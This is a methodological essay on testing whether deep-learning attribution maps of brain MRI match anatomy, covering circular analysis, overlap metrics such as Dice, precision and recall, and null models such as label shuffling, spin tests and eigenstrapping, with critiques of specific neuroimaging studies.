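Instead of covering parts of a scan, one can train separate networks on different parts and compare their accuracy. *Estimating brain age based on a healthy population with deep learning* (2019) did this with sets of three neighbouring slices. The most developed version is SliceMap, by Jiang, Wu and Qin (2026), in *SliceMap*, who tested it on sex classification with 9,938 ADNI scans from 2,258 people. It works as follows:

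1. Choose about 40 slices in each of the three directions (side to side, front to back, top to bottom) and train a small two-dimensional network on each.
2. Pick the best slice in each direction by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between predicted and true labels.
3. On each chosen slice, move a 15 × 15 pixel window in steps of five pixels. Replace what it covers with the same part of a "neutral" scan, one that the network finds hardest to classify, and record the change in output.
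4. Reverse the sign for women, so that a positive score always means that the patch supported the correct answer.
5. Keep each person's top 5% of pixels, count how often each pixel is kept, and smooth the result slightly.
6. Look for a location that scores highly in all three directions.

The best slices had MCCs of about 0.60, with accuracies near 80%. Jiang and colleagues chose a cube of 24 × 24 × 24 voxels near the midline, around the anterior cingulate cortex and the front of the corpus callosum, where earlier studies had also reported sex differences. To check this choice, they trained one three-dimensional network on that cube alone and another on a cube of the same size from an area with low attribution. The network trained on the chosen cube reached an MCC of 0.457, and the other reached 0.304.

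This follow-up is the best part of the design because it tests the region with a new model instead of relying on the map's brightness. It also shows that information about sex is widespread, because the supposedly uninformative cube still gave 65% accuracy, while always answering "male" would be right for about 54% of the scans. Comparing the result with those from many randomly placed cubes would show how unusual 0.457 is.

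The evidence for the cube's location is weaker than the description suggests. The cube spans coronal (front-to-back) slices 141 to 164, but the best coronal slice was number 97. Jiang and colleagues cited slice 149 as support instead, so the three best slices did not converge on one place. They also ignored bright areas near the edge of the maps because they thought these were more likely to come from skull or background. That may be right, but they made this anatomical judgement after seeing the map.

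Their simulation was an easy test. They doubled the brightness of a small cube in women's scans, and every slice through the cube then gave an MCC of 1.00, while other slices hardly changed. When they applied SliceMap to Alzheimer's disease, with 371 matched pairs of patients and controls, performance was modest and varied too much between runs for them to locate a region. They attribute this to the sample size. A hospital with a few hundred scans would probably have the same problem.

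SliceMap's slice accuracy shows where information about the label is available, whereas an attribution map is supposed to show what information one whole-brain network uses. Slice accuracy may be more useful for finding affected anatomy, since a whole-brain network can leave a diseased region unused if other regions are enough to predict the label. But SliceMap can't explain the decisions of an existing whole-brain classifier.

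### Choices to fix before seeing the reference

Two ways of handling signs, three smoothing widths, three thresholds, four regional summaries and three atlases make 216 possible analyses. Some will match almost any reference map better than others do, so choosing the analysis that best matches the reference would bias the comparison.

Before opening the reference, the researcher should write a plan that states how to treat signs, how to scale and average across people, and which smoothing width, threshold, main regional summary, atlas and atlas version to use. The plan should also state the smallest region to be scored, the order of the steps, and any rule for excluding the edge of the brain. For clusters, it should set a minimum size and define which voxels count as neighbours.

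Researchers can test these settings on a network trained on a corrected regional measure, such as that of Siegel and colleagues for the hippocampus. Because the target region is known, they can pick the summary that ranks it first most reliably. For a structural map without such a test, the absolute mean is a reasonable main score, with the signed and absolute sums reported beside it and very small regions left out. Researchers should also save the full list of regions, because a top ten doesn't show whether an expected region came eleventh or last.

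## Comparing the map with an independent region-based analysis

With the scoring plan written, the researcher can open the reference map. The value of a match depends on how many errors the two analyses could share. Suppose a study has 50 patients and 50 controls. In any region,

observed difference = true difference + accident of who took part

If the disease doesn't affect a region, any difference between the two groups of 50 is due to chance, with a standard error of √(2/50) = 0.2 standard deviations. Of 100 such regions, about five will differ by more than 0.39 standard deviations. VBM on these 100 people will highlight those five regions. A network trained on the same people may also use them, because a chance difference helps it fit the training labels just as well as a real one. The two maps would then agree in highlighting regions that the disease doesn't affect. If VBM uses other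 people, the chance differences it finds will mostly be in other regions.

### Six kinds of reference

| Reference | People | Scans | Errors it can share with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| VBM on the training participants | Same | Same | Sampling accidents, confounds, scanner effects, processing |
| VBM on held-out participants | Different | Different, often from the same scanners | Confounds, scanner effects, processing |
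| Meta-analysis of other cohorts | Different | Different | Problems common to the whole field, such as head motion |
| Regional volumes | Either | Usually the same | Flaws in the scan, processing |
| Lesion outlines | Same | The same, or another type of scan | Flaws in the scan |
| Tissue examined after death | Same | None | Very few |

A hospital with one cohort can train the network on some participants and run VBM on the rest. This prevents chance features of one sample from affecting both analyses, but it reduces statistical power and doesn't remove confounds. In the ADNI sample that Wang and colleagues used, all 34 people from the study's third phase were patients. A network could learn to recognise that phase's scans, and VBM on a held-out part of the sample would have the same imbalance. A meta-analysis of other cohorts would avoid that imbalance, but many researchers use ADNI's scans,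 so anyone relying on a meta-analysis needs to check that it doesn't include the same people.

Regional volumes can serve as a reference only when the researcher relates them to the true label. Lesion outlines are specific to each person, so they can test an individual map and not just a group average. They show where the damage is, but not whether the network's prediction depended on it.

Examining brain tissue under a microscope after death comes closest to full independence, because it involves no scanner. An autopsy report that a brain contained a certain protein gives a better training label, but it can serve as a reference map only if the pathologist also recorded how much of the protein each region contained. The person may also have died years after the scan.

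Many papers use none of these and compare their map with a list of regions from the literature. This can be a weak test, as in *Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps* (Jelitzki, Reichenbach and Windberger, 2026). Jelitzki and colleagues trained seven networks on scans of 101 people with schizophrenia and 91 controls, and kept the two with the most plausible Grad-CAM maps. For each network, they found the 1% of voxels where the maps of patients and controls differed most clearly. The two networks had none of these voxels in common, yet Jelitzki and colleagues concluded that both fitted earlier research, which reports changes in frontal, temporal and subcortical regions. Those regions make up more than half of the cerebrum, so almost any map would fit. Scoring both maps against an earlier VBM analysis of the same data set would have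 been a stricter test, though not an independent one.

### Circular analysis

An analysis is circular when researchers use the same data to choose a region and to test it. If 100 independent regions are all unaffected by the disease, and each has a 5% chance of showing a significant group difference, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A researcher who picks the region with the largest difference and tests it in the same people will therefore almost always find a significant difference, but in new people that region has only a 5% chance of showing one. Training a network favours whatever separates the groups in its training set, although it doesn't explicitly pick the region with the largest difference. The regions highlighted in the network's map are therefore likely to differ between the groups in those same people.

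Jiménez-Farfán, Constantine-Macias and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Explainable 3D vision transformer framework for detecting brain anomalies in neuropsychiatric subtypes*. They trained a network to sort 364 untreated people with Parkinson's disease into four groups by whether they had apathy, impulse-control problems, both or neither. They made maps for all 364, including people in the training data, and marked the areas where the maps differed between groups. Then they measured the anatomy of those areas in the same people.

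Volume, cortical thickness and other measures of shape showed no significant differences. The analysis also included 94 texture features, which describe how brightness varies between neighbouring voxels. Eight of these differed between patients with neither condition and the 23 patients with both, although group membership explained only 2 to 3% of the variation in each feature. All eight differences were in the area that the maps had marked for that comparison. Testing 94 features in four areas meant 376 initial tests, of which about 19 would reach the 5% level by chance.

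Jiménez-Farfán and colleagues used the maps to choose which atlas parcels to measure, which makes their analysis circular. They say they avoided circularity by measuring texture in standard parcels instead of in the highlighted voxels, but the atlas fixes only the boundaries of each parcel. Their negative control, the rest of the brain, showed no texture differences, but it is a weak control because averaging over such a large and varied area would hide a local difference. Parcels of similar size that the maps had not highlighted would be a fairer control.

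The lack of differences in shape deserves more attention than it got. Jiménez-Farfán and colleagues describe their maps as consistent with their earlier VBM study, which used the same patient database and found less grey matter in frontal regions, but their new measurements in those regions did not reproduce that finding.

The remedy is to choose regions using data from one half of the participants and test them in the other half, as with clusters formed from a map. In this study, that would have left 11 or 12 people with both conditions in each half, too few to detect anything but a large effect.

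### When both analyses make the same mistake

Splitting the participants doesn't help if the software makes the same mistake in both halves. Suppose the skull-removal program removes a little extra cortex from shrunken brains. VBM will then show less grey matter along the surface of patients' brains. A network may classify by the altered outline, much as the networks of Tinauer and colleagues did, and its map will highlight the same rim. The two maps will match, both in these participants and in new patients.

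Head motion can do the same without any fault in the software. If patients move more than controls, their scans are blurrier, so the software measures thinner cortex and the network can use the blur to tell the groups apart. Running the two analyses through different software addresses software faults but not motion. To address motion, the reference has to come from another type of scan or from tissue.

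### Measuring the overlap

To calculate an overlap, the researcher applies a threshold to the attribution map, so that each voxel is either highlighted or not, and counts the voxels that it shares with the reference:

precision = shared voxels / voxels in the map

recall = shared voxels / voxels in the reference

Dice = 2 × shared voxels / (voxels in the map + voxels in the reference)

Dice is also the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), and it can hide opposite failures. Suppose the reference has 20,000 voxels:

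| | Voxels in map | Shared voxels | Precision | Recall | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 10,000 | 8,250 | 82.5% | 41.25% | 0.55 |
| Map B | 40,000 | 16,500 | 41.25% | 82.5% | 0.55 |

Map A highlights mostly affected anatomy but misses more than half of it. Map B finds most of the affected anatomy, but more than half of what it highlights lies elsewhere. Map B is a much bigger concern for someone looking for new disease regions, so a report should include precision and recall as well as Dice. A precision-recall curve shows both at every threshold.

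An ROC curve is less useful here. It plots recall against the false positive rate, which is the share of voxels outside the reference that the map highlights. If the brain has 1.5 million voxels, map B's 23,500 wrong voxels are only 1.6% of the 1,480,000 outside the reference, so its false positive rate looks excellent. Wang and colleagues had this problem in their Alzheimer's study, where the area under the ROC curves kept rising with more smoothing until the maps selected no voxels at all.

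### Alzheimer's maps against 77 earlier studies

That study, from 2022, was an early attempt to score attribution maps numerically instead of judging them by eye. Wang and colleagues trained networks on the 502 ADNI scans and compared the maps with a reference built from 77 VBM studies, published in 58 articles. The studies covered 3,817 people, 1,699 of them with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment, and reported 773 affected locations. They built the reference with activation likelihood estimation, which places a blurred blob at each reported location, combines the blobs, and keeps the clusters where reports converge more than in a thousand random rearrangements. The resulting map shows where studies tend to report their strongest effects, not the full extent of the diseased tissue.

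The researchers tried 32 networks (four designs in eight sizes) and chose the most accurate one without regard to its map. It classified 87% of scans correctly in cross-validation. Each person's map came from a version of the network that had not trained on that person, and the researchers averaged the 502 maps for each attribution method. The methods were Integrated Gradients, LRP and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. For comparison, they used the weights of a linear support vector machine, which was 81% accurate.

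They first checked the procedure on artificial data. They took one healthy person's scan, made 10,000 noisy copies, and brightened the hippocampus by a random amount in half of them. A second set of 10,000 images came from 250 healthy people, with 40 copies each. New, smaller networks learned to tell the altered images from the others with about 90% accuracy, and the hippocampus served as the reference. The table gives each method's best Dice overlap and, for the real patients, the smoothing that produced it.

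| Map | Artificial, one brain | Artificial, 250 brains | Real patients | Smoothing, real patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.703 | 0.804 | 0.550 | 4 mm |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.540 | 8 mm |
| LRP | 0.581 | 0.766 | 0.502 | 7 mm |
| Linear model weights | 0.694 | 0.744 | 0.479 | 12 mm |

If a map and the reference are the same size, a Dice of 0.55 means that 55% of each lies inside the other. Wang and colleagues call this moderately good, but how good it is also depends on what an unrelated map would score. The best maps for all three methods included the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. The artificial test was easier because it brightened the hippocampus without changing its shape, whereas Alzheimer's disease shrinks the hippocampus and changes the tissue around it.

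### The best of 850

Each figure in the table is the highest Dice score that Wang and colleagues found for that method. For every method, they took absolute values, tried 17 levels of smoothing (none, and 16 widths from 1 to 32 mm) and 50 thresholds, and compared all 850 resulting maps with the reference. They therefore used the same reference to choose the settings and to score them, which is circular analysis again, applied to settings instead of regions. They describe the search openly and defend it on the grounds that nobody knows how much blur the original studies and the meta-analysis had introduced.

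A held-out choice would fix this:

1. Divide the 58 articles at random into two halves and build a reference map from each. Keep each article whole, because one article can report several analyses of the same patients.
2. Choose the smoothing and threshold for each method on the first reference.
3. Apply those settings to the second reference and record the Dice overlap once.
4. Repeat with many random divisions, and report the average and the spread.

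The scores would probably fall only a little, because two settings can't change a map much and neighbouring settings give nearly the same result. Some of the fall would come from using half as many studies for each reference. The order of the methods could change more easily, since Integrated Gradients led Guided Grad-CAM by only 0.010. Wang and colleagues report that smoothing raised the score of Integrated Gradients by up to 0.19 and that of Guided Grad-CAM by up to 0.16. If they measured these gains from the unsmoothed maps, as the wording suggests, Guided Grad-CAM would have led without smoothing, scoring about 0.38 against 0.36 for Integrated Gradients.

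Maps score better when their smoothing matches the reference's blur, and holding out half of the articles wouldn't remove this advantage, because both halves are equally blurred. In the artificial test, where the reference had sharp edges, the three network methods did best with 1 mm of smoothing or none. With the meta-analysis as the reference, they needed 4 to 8 mm. Much of the smoothing therefore seems to make up for blur in the reference. A researcher could set one width for all methods in advance, based on the blur that the meta-analysis software applies.

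Another option is to report results across a range of thresholds instead of choosing one. In *Explainable Deep Learning for MRI-Negative Temporal Lobe Epilepsy*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculated the share of each region's voxels that passed each of 17 thresholds, from 0.10 to 0.90 of the map's normalised range. Their 101 patients had scans that had looked normal to two neuroradiologists, so they had no lesion outlines to tune a threshold against. A study with a reference could report precision and recall across a similar range.

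### The linear model and the later ranking

Wang and colleagues concluded that deep networks can give more meaningful maps than linear models, but the size of the advantage depends on how one draws the linear model's map. A later conference abstract, *Quantifying Deep Learning Interpretability in Alzheimer's Disease Research* (Wang, Honnorat and colleagues, 2025), repeated the three network scores but gave the linear model 0.363 instead of 0.479. The new score is based on the linear model's "activation patterns", which show how strongly each voxel varies with the model's output, instead of its weights. This change alone increased the lead of Integrated Gradients over the linear model from 0.07 to 0.19.

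The lower score is surprising because activation patterns should resemble a VBM reference more closely than weights do. Weights can be large for suppressors, while activation patterns, like VBM, describe each voxel's own association. The abstract does not explain the result. The linear model was also six percentage points less accurate than the network, so its poorer map may be due to the weaker model and be weak evidence about linear models in general.

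Later benchmarks support parts of the 2022 ranking. LRP did badly again in the tests by Siegel and colleagues, two of whom, Ritter and Habes, had also worked on the 2022 paper. Input × Gradient, a close relative of Integrated Gradients, did well. SmoothGrad came first in those tests but was not part of the 2022 comparison. Guided Grad-CAM's near tie for first place in 2022 now looks doubtful. The method combines Grad-CAM, which often missed the known region, with guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights. Averaging 502 maps and blurring them by 8 mm may have hidden such faults. A moderate overlap with a blurred group reference is therefore weak evidence that a method works on a single patient.

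### Comparing attribution with measured anatomy across people

Hofmann, Goltermann and colleagues (2025), in *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis*, tested whether people with more attribution in a region also have thinner or smaller tissue there, rather than whether two images overlap. Their networks estimated age from scans from a large population study in Leipzig, with an average error of about four years. They set the networks' starting point to the sample's average age, so positive LRP attribution is evidence that a person is older than average. They added up the attribution in each region for each of 1,855 people aged 18 to 82, then correlated these totals across people with the region's measured thickness or volume.

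They also used fractional anisotropy, a diffusion MRI measure of how strongly water moves in one direction along nerve fibres. It usually falls with age. It comes from a separate scan, so it is a more independent reference than volumes measured on the network's own input. They had it for a slightly different group of 1,872 people.

| Measured feature | Significant correlations in the expected direction | Strongest correlation |
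|---|---|---|
| Cortical thickness | 42 of 68 regions | −0.44, right inferior parietal |
| Cortical volume | 44 of 68 regions | −0.40, left inferior temporal |
| Volume of deep structures, brain stem and cerebellum | 19 regions | −0.52, left cerebellar grey matter |
| Volume of ventricles and other fluid | 5 regions | 0.69, right lateral ventricle |
| Fractional anisotropy, T1-weighted maps | 29 of 48 regions | −0.31, right tapetum |

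Hofmann and colleagues also expected the networks to use perivascular spaces, the fluid-filled channels around small blood vessels. These spaces grow with age, and their volume correlated with age at 0.40 in this sample. But in the maps from T1-weighted scans, they had no more attribution than the rest of the brain, even after the researchers widened the outlines to include the edges. In the maps from FLAIR scans, which show white matter damage as bright, they had more attribution than the brain's average, but no more than the average of the brain's positive attribution. This negative result makes the other results more credible because it shows that the method doesn't produce a link for every feature that changes with age.

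The correlations need a stricter test because Hofmann and colleagues did not adjust them for age. Attributions add up to the predicted age, so older people tend to have higher attribution in many regions. They also have thinner cortex in many regions. If attribution in a region correlates with age at 0.6, thickness correlates with age at −0.5, and the two have no other connection, attribution and thickness will still correlate at 0.6 × −0.5 = −0.30. This is stronger than the average of −0.20 that the study found for thickness. Correlating the two among people of the same age would remove this effect. Comparing mismatched regions would also help. If attribution in the hippocampus follows occipital thickness as closely as it follows hippocampal volume, the correlation reflects ageing in general.

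The correlation for the ventricles is the largest but the least convincing, because a larger ventricle has more voxels to add up, so its total attribution grows even if the attribution per voxel stays at the same positive value. It also has a longer edge, and LRP tends to highlight sharp edges. In tissue that shrinks with age, having fewer voxels to add up would weaken a negative correlation, so the one found for the cerebellum is harder to dismiss. It was also unexpected, because earlier research had found a weaker link with age in the cerebellum than in the hippocampus. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the cerebellum's role in ageing may be underrated, but also that their software may measure it poorly.

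### Correlating the prediction instead of the map

In their UK Biobank study of age and sex, *Generalizable and explainable deep learning for brain MRI*, Juglan, Ligero and colleagues (2026) numerically compared 139 regional volumes with predictions rather than with the attribution map. They trained their best network on 34,918 people and tested it on 12,472 from another scanning centre. It estimated age with an average error of 2.66 years and identified sex almost perfectly. They then correlated each volume with the network's prediction and, separately, with the person's true age or sex. The two sets of correlations were similar across all regions, which they took as strong alignment between the predictions and the anatomy.

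Any accurate network would produce this result. Predicted and true age correlated at 0.89. If the network's errors are unrelated to a region's volume, then

correlation of volume with predicted age = 0.89 × correlation of volume with true age

A region whose volume correlates with true age at −0.30 will correlate with predicted age at about −0.27, whether or not the network used that region. If a network estimated age equally well from the ventricles alone, its predictions could still show nearly the same correlation with cerebellar volume. For sex, the predictions were so close to the labels that the two sets of correlations could hardly have differed. A region would stand out only if its volume correlated clearly better with the prediction than with the label.

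Juglan and colleagues inspected their Input × Gradient attribution maps by eye. The maps highlighted the brain stem, deep structures and several other areas for both tasks, and looked much the same in all four cohorts. Juglan and colleagues suggest that the network may have found anatomy that generalises, but they advise caution about such maps and call for more validation. The network's average error for age roughly doubled outside UK Biobank, to between 5 and 6 years, while the maps changed little. Some of the consistency may come from the method, because aligned scans look alike and Input × Gradient maps can resemble the scan.

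The study already has what it needs for a proper comparison. The researchers could score the attribution map in the same 139 regions, then correlate two rankings of those regions, one by attribution score and the other by the correlation between each region's volume and the true label.

### Six diseases of the ageing brain

*Multi-modal deep learning and explainable AI for predicting multiple dementia-related neuropathologies* (Chattopadhyay, Kush and colleagues, 2026) used unusually good labels, taken from autopsies of 950 people who had brain scans while alive. Pathologists recorded six kinds of damage: amyloid plaques, tau tangles, amyloid in the blood vessels (cerebral amyloid angiopathy), deposits of the protein TDP-43, Lewy bodies, and severe cell loss in the hippocampus (hippocampal sclerosis). Each label applies to the whole person and gives no location on the scan, so the reference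 maps came from VBM.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues ran VBM on 512 people from the data used for the networks, so the two analyses shared people and scans. However, the analyses used different processing software, and the VBM adjusted for scanning site. The researchers reasonably point out that agreement with the maps is therefore less likely to come from differences between sites. Chance features of the sample and head motion could still affect both analyses.

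The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy for people with the condition and the accuracy for people without it. Chance is 0.5. The third column is for a model that did not use scans. Its inputs were age, sex, clinical diagnosis, the time between scan and death, and variants of APOE, a gene that affects the risk of Alzheimer's disease.

| Pathology | Network, scan only | Model without the scan | VBM result |
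|---|---|---|---|
| Amyloid plaques | 0.721 | 0.674 | Significant |
| Tau tangles | 0.638 | 0.717 | Significant |
| Amyloid in blood vessels | 0.530 | 0.783 | Significant |
| TDP-43 | 0.792 | 0.786 | Not significant |
| Lewy bodies | 0.541 | 0.556 | Not significant |
| Hippocampal sclerosis | 0.556 | 0.647 | None given |

Chattopadhyay and colleagues made maps with six attribution methods and compared them with the VBM maps by eye, without calculating an overlap. They report considerable overlap, though the methods often disagreed with one another. The match was clearest for tau, where SmoothGrad and LRP both highlighted the temporal lobes, where VBM found the strongest effect. The maps also highlighted the brain stem, which the researchers had not expected, and many were much stronger on one side of the brain, although these diseases usually affect both.

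They count the overlap for amyloid, tau and blood-vessel amyloid as evidence for the maps. The overlap for blood-vessel amyloid can't count as it stands, because the network was barely better than chance. It had learned almost nothing about the condition, so a map of its decisions can't show where the condition affects the brain. If that map still resembles the VBM result, then a map can do so even when its network has learned almost nothing, which weakens the case for amyloid and tau. The map for hippocampal sclerosis has the same problem. It highlighted the hippocampus, as it should, but came from a network with a balanced accuracy of 0.556.

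TDP-43 is the best candidate for a case where the network detected more than VBM, since the network was most accurate for TDP-43 and VBM found nothing. But the VBM comparison included only 241 people, 76 of them with TDP-43, so it may have missed a real effect. It also adjusted for age and diagnosis, which the network did not. The model without the scan did almost as well as the network, so the network may simply have detected old age and dementia.

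### Saying in advance what would count against the map

Chattopadhyay and colleagues write that overlap with VBM "supports the biological validity of the deep learning model explanations", and that attribution maps have advantages over VBM because they can reveal subtle features beyond differences in volume. Each claim is reasonable alone, but together they leave no result that could count against the maps. If VBM also finds a highlighted region, that is taken as confirmation, and if VBM doesn't find it, that is taken as a sign that the map is more sensitive.

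Overlap with VBM and a lack of overlap can't both, on their own, be evidence that a map is valid. Suppose the odds that a map is valid are even, and that a valid map would overlap with VBM 80% of the time and an invalid one 40% of the time. Seeing an overlap raises the probability that the map is valid from 50% to 67%, since 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.67. Seeing none lowers it to 25%, since 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25. Whatever the numbers, if overlap makes validity more likely, a lack of overlap must make it less likely. The lack of overlap may be only weak evidence against the map, and there may be a good explanation for it, but it doesn't support the map unless something else confirms the extra regions.

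Chattopadhyay and colleagues call their comparison qualitative and their group maps exploratory. They say the brain-stem and one-sided highlights probably come from faults in the attribution methods, imperfect alignment, or features merely correlated with the disease. But they set no rule beforehand for telling such faults from greater sensitivity. They relied on their expectations, so the map could only confirm existing beliefs about anatomy.

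A study of this kind could write down the following before anyone looks at the maps:

| Possible result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The network is no better than chance on new people | Its map is not evidence about the disease |
| The network adds nothing to age, sex and diagnosis | The map may show ageing or dementia in general |
| The tau map overlaps with the VBM map for amyloid as much as with the one for tau | The overlap is not specific to tau |
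| An extra region's measured anatomy predicts the label in new people, after adjusting for age and diagnosis | The claim of greater sensitivity gains support |
| An extra region's measured anatomy does not predict the label in new people | The claim of greater sensitivity loses support |
| A VBM region is missing from the map, but replacing its tissue changes the network's output | The map is not faithful |

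The measurements in an extra region should include texture as well as volume, since the claim is that the network detects more than volume. The plan should also set the smallest improvement in prediction that would count and a sample large enough to detect it. Otherwise, a failure to predict would mean little. For tau, the pathologists' notes could allow a further test if they recorded the amount in each region. Among people with similar total amounts of tau, attribution in the temporal lobe should be higher in those with more tau there.

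## Testing whether the agreement exceeds chance and repeats

Such a plan also has to state how much overlap counts as agreement, because two unrelated maps share some voxels by accident. Suppose the brain has N voxels, the thresholded attribution map covers a fraction p of them, and the reference covers a fraction q. If the maps are independent, they share about pqN voxels, so

expected Dice ≈ 2pqN / (pN + qN) = 2pq / (p + q)

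Two maps that each cover 5% of the brain should therefore reach a Dice of about 0.05 by chance. Two maps of equal size would each have to cover 55% of the brain to match the best score in Wang and colleagues' Alzheimer's study by chance. But the formula sets a very low standard for real maps, so the score is less impressive than this comparison suggests.

Both maps favour grey matter, which raises the overlap expected by chance. If each map covers 5% of the volume at random, the expected Dice is 0.05. If both maps lie entirely inside grey matter, and grey matter makes up 40% of the volume, each map covers 12.5% of the grey matter and the expected Dice rises to 0.125.

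The other reason is smoothness, which makes high scores by accident far more common without changing the average. Suppose a brain has a million voxels and two maps each highlight 50,000 of them. If the highlighted voxels are scattered at random, the Dice will nearly always fall between 0.048 and 0.052. If the brain is instead divided into 20 equal blocks and each map highlights one whole block at random, the average Dice over many unrelated pairs is still 0.05, but one pair in 20 overlaps perfectly.

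Correlations between regional scores have the same problem. NiSpace's *Null map performance*, a benchmark for software that compares brain maps, estimates that regional maps of realistic smoothness have only about 10 effective degrees of freedom, whether the atlas has 70 regions or 400. A correlation above 0.14 would be significant at the 5% level with 200 independent regions, but with 10 degrees of freedom the threshold is 0.58. The correlation between two unrelated maps will therefore exceed 0.14 about two-thirds of the time. In the benchmark, a test that shuffled the regional values without accounting for which regions are neighbours had a similar false-positive rate, 60 to 70%.

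A better standard comes from null maps, which resemble the real map but have no true relation to the label or the reference. The researcher scores each null map against the reference exactly as for the real map, and calculates

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of null maps and b is the number that score at least as high as the real one. With 19 null maps the smallest possible p-value is 0.05, and with 999 it is 0.001.

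### Null maps from shuffled diagnoses

Training on shuffled labels has already served to expose maps that ignore what the network learned. Repeated many times, it also gives a null distribution:

1. Shuffle the diagnoses among the participants.
2. Train the network from scratch with the original settings.
3. Map the same held-out scans, then average, smooth and threshold the maps as before.
4. Record the overlap with the reference.
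5. Start again with a new shuffle.

Comparing the real map with the null maps tests whether the agreement depends on a link between the scans and the diagnosis. The null maps come from the same scans, network design and attribution method as the real map, so they should be biased towards grey matter, tissue edges and ventricles to much the same degree. This makes them a more relevant null for an attribution map than maps matched only for smoothness.

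The shuffled networks should also go through the same search for settings. In Wang and colleagues' study, a fair null score would be each shuffled network's best result over the same 850 combinations of smoothing and threshold.

If the diagnosis is linked to something else, such as the scanner, shuffling everybody's labels breaks that link as well as the one with the disease. When most patients come from one scanner, a network could then exceed the null agreement by recognising the scanner. Shuffling labels only among people from the same scanner keeps the link between diagnosis and scanner in the null data. If 80% of one scanner's participants were patients before the shuffle, 80% still are afterwards.

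The main drawback of shuffling is the computing time, because each shuffle requires training a new network. Gotsopoulos, Saarimäki and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducibility of importance extraction methods in neural network based fMRI classification*, could run 1,000 shuffles because their network had no hidden layers and each brain image had only 28,586 voxels. In the pilot work for Siegel and colleagues' tests, each network took two days to train. At that rate, 999 shuffles would take one processor more than five years. A network trained on a few hundred scans should be much faster.

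Some studies train a few networks on shuffled labels to check chance accuracy rather than to test the map. In *Adding the third dimension*, Kaestner, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2024) trained a network to recognise temporal lobe epilepsy from 1,178 scans, half of them from healthy people. Its median accuracy was 86.4%, compared with 51.1% for five runs with shuffled training labels. Five runs are enough to confirm that chance accuracy is near 50%, but too few for a significance test of the map.

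### Null maps with the same smoothness

Surrogate maps require no retraining. The researcher takes the finished attribution map and makes artificial maps that are equally smooth but have their peaks in random places. Koussis, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation through random rotation*, describe how a popular program, BrainSMASH, does it:

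1. Measure how quickly the map's values diverge as the distance between two points grows (a curve called the variogram).
2. Shuffle the values among all the points, which destroys the smoothness.
3. Smooth and rescale the shuffled map until its variogram resembles the original.
4. Compare the result with the reference, and repeat with a new shuffle.

Koussis and colleagues propose an alternative called eigenstrapping. It breaks the map into wave patterns that fit the shape of the brain, from long waves to short ones. It then randomly mixes patterns of similar wavelength and adds the results together at the original strengths. The new map has as much coarse and fine detail as the old one, but in different places.

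The spin test moves the whole map instead. Bazinet, Liu and Misic (2025), in *The effect of spherical projection on spin tests for brain maps*, set out its steps:

1. Inflate the folded surface of the cortex into a sphere, carrying the map's values along.
2. Rotate the sphere by a random angle.
3. Give each point on the original sphere the value that now lies nearest to it, and return to the folded surface.
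4. Compare the rotated map with the unrotated reference, and repeat.

Surrogate maps and spin tests both check whether the map's peaks line up with the reference better than an equally smooth map's peaks would by chance. Neither test uses the network, so passing doesn't show that the network learned anything about the disease. An edge filter that outlines the ventricles could easily pass against a reference that includes enlarged ventricles. If the real map stays within the grey matter, the surrogates should too, or the test will be too easy to pass.

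The spin test is a poor choice for Alzheimer's disease in particular, because the sphere represents only the cortical surface and leaves out the hippocampus, the amygdala and other deep structures. Rotation also moves the medial wall, an area on the inner side of each hemisphere with no cortical data, into the middle of the map, where it leaves a hole.

The actual error rate of these tests doesn't always match the nominal rate. Koussis and colleagues generated 1,000 pairs of unrelated maps at each of seven levels of smoothness and counted how often each test found a significant correlation at the 5% threshold. NiSpace places most real brain maps between smoothness levels 1 and 2 on the same scale.

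| Null map | False positives, level 2 | False positives, level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenstrapping | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| Spin test | 7.4% | 12.3% |
| BrainSMASH | 29.2% | 36.3% |

Eigenstrapping performed best in a comparison run by its inventors, who adjusted the number of wave patterns to the smoothness of the maps, using between three and eight for the smoothest. It had a low false-positive rate but missed many true correlations between very smooth maps.

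Bazinet and colleagues traced the spin test's excess false positives to inflating the cortex into a sphere, which stretches some distances more than others. When they generated maps directly on a sphere, the false positive rate was 5% at every level of smoothness. When they generated maps on the folded cortex, the rate rose with smoothness. Discarding the 77.5% of rotations that distorted distances most brought the rate back to about 5%. Discarding even more made the test too strict, possibly because the remaining rotated maps looked too much like the original.

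The choice of null can determine whether a result is significant. Koussis and colleagues compared a map of gene expression with a map of cognitive function and got p = 0.008 with BrainSMASH, 0.062 with the spin test and 0.39 with eigenstrapping. It therefore makes sense to report results from more than one null, as *Assortative mixing in micro-architecturally annotated brain connectomes* did for its maps of brain tissue. Software makes this fairly easy, and neuromaps' *Spatial nulls for significance testing* lists four kinds of null for voxel or surface data and eight for regional scores.

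NiSpace warns that its spatial nulls give too many false positives on maps with no smoothness, because the nulls add smoothness to the surrogate maps. A speckled, unsmoothed gradient map may have almost none, so the test should use the smoothed map or the regional scores named in the analysis plan.

### Correcting for many voxels or regions

Finding which voxels or regions stand out requires many tests, rather than the single test needed for one overlap score. Gotsopoulos and colleagues used their shuffled networks to set a separate threshold for each voxel at p = 0.01. With 28,586 voxels, they expected about 280 to pass their thresholds by chance.

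The Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests, would require p < 0.0000017 at each voxel. No permutation test can produce so small a value with fewer than about 570,000 null maps. A cheaper solution is to use the maximum:

1. Find the highest voxel score in each null map.
2. Sort these maxima and take the 95th percentile.
3. Apply that value as the threshold for every voxel in the real map.

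Only 5% of the null maps have any voxel above this threshold, so the risk of any false positive is 5%. 1,000 null maps are enough to set it. The method also adjusts to smoothness, because a smooth map has fewer independent chances of producing a high peak. It works badly if some places, such as the ventricle edges, have high scores in every null map, because they then set the threshold for the entire brain. Subtracting each voxel's average over the null maps from its score and dividing by its standard deviation over those maps fixes this.

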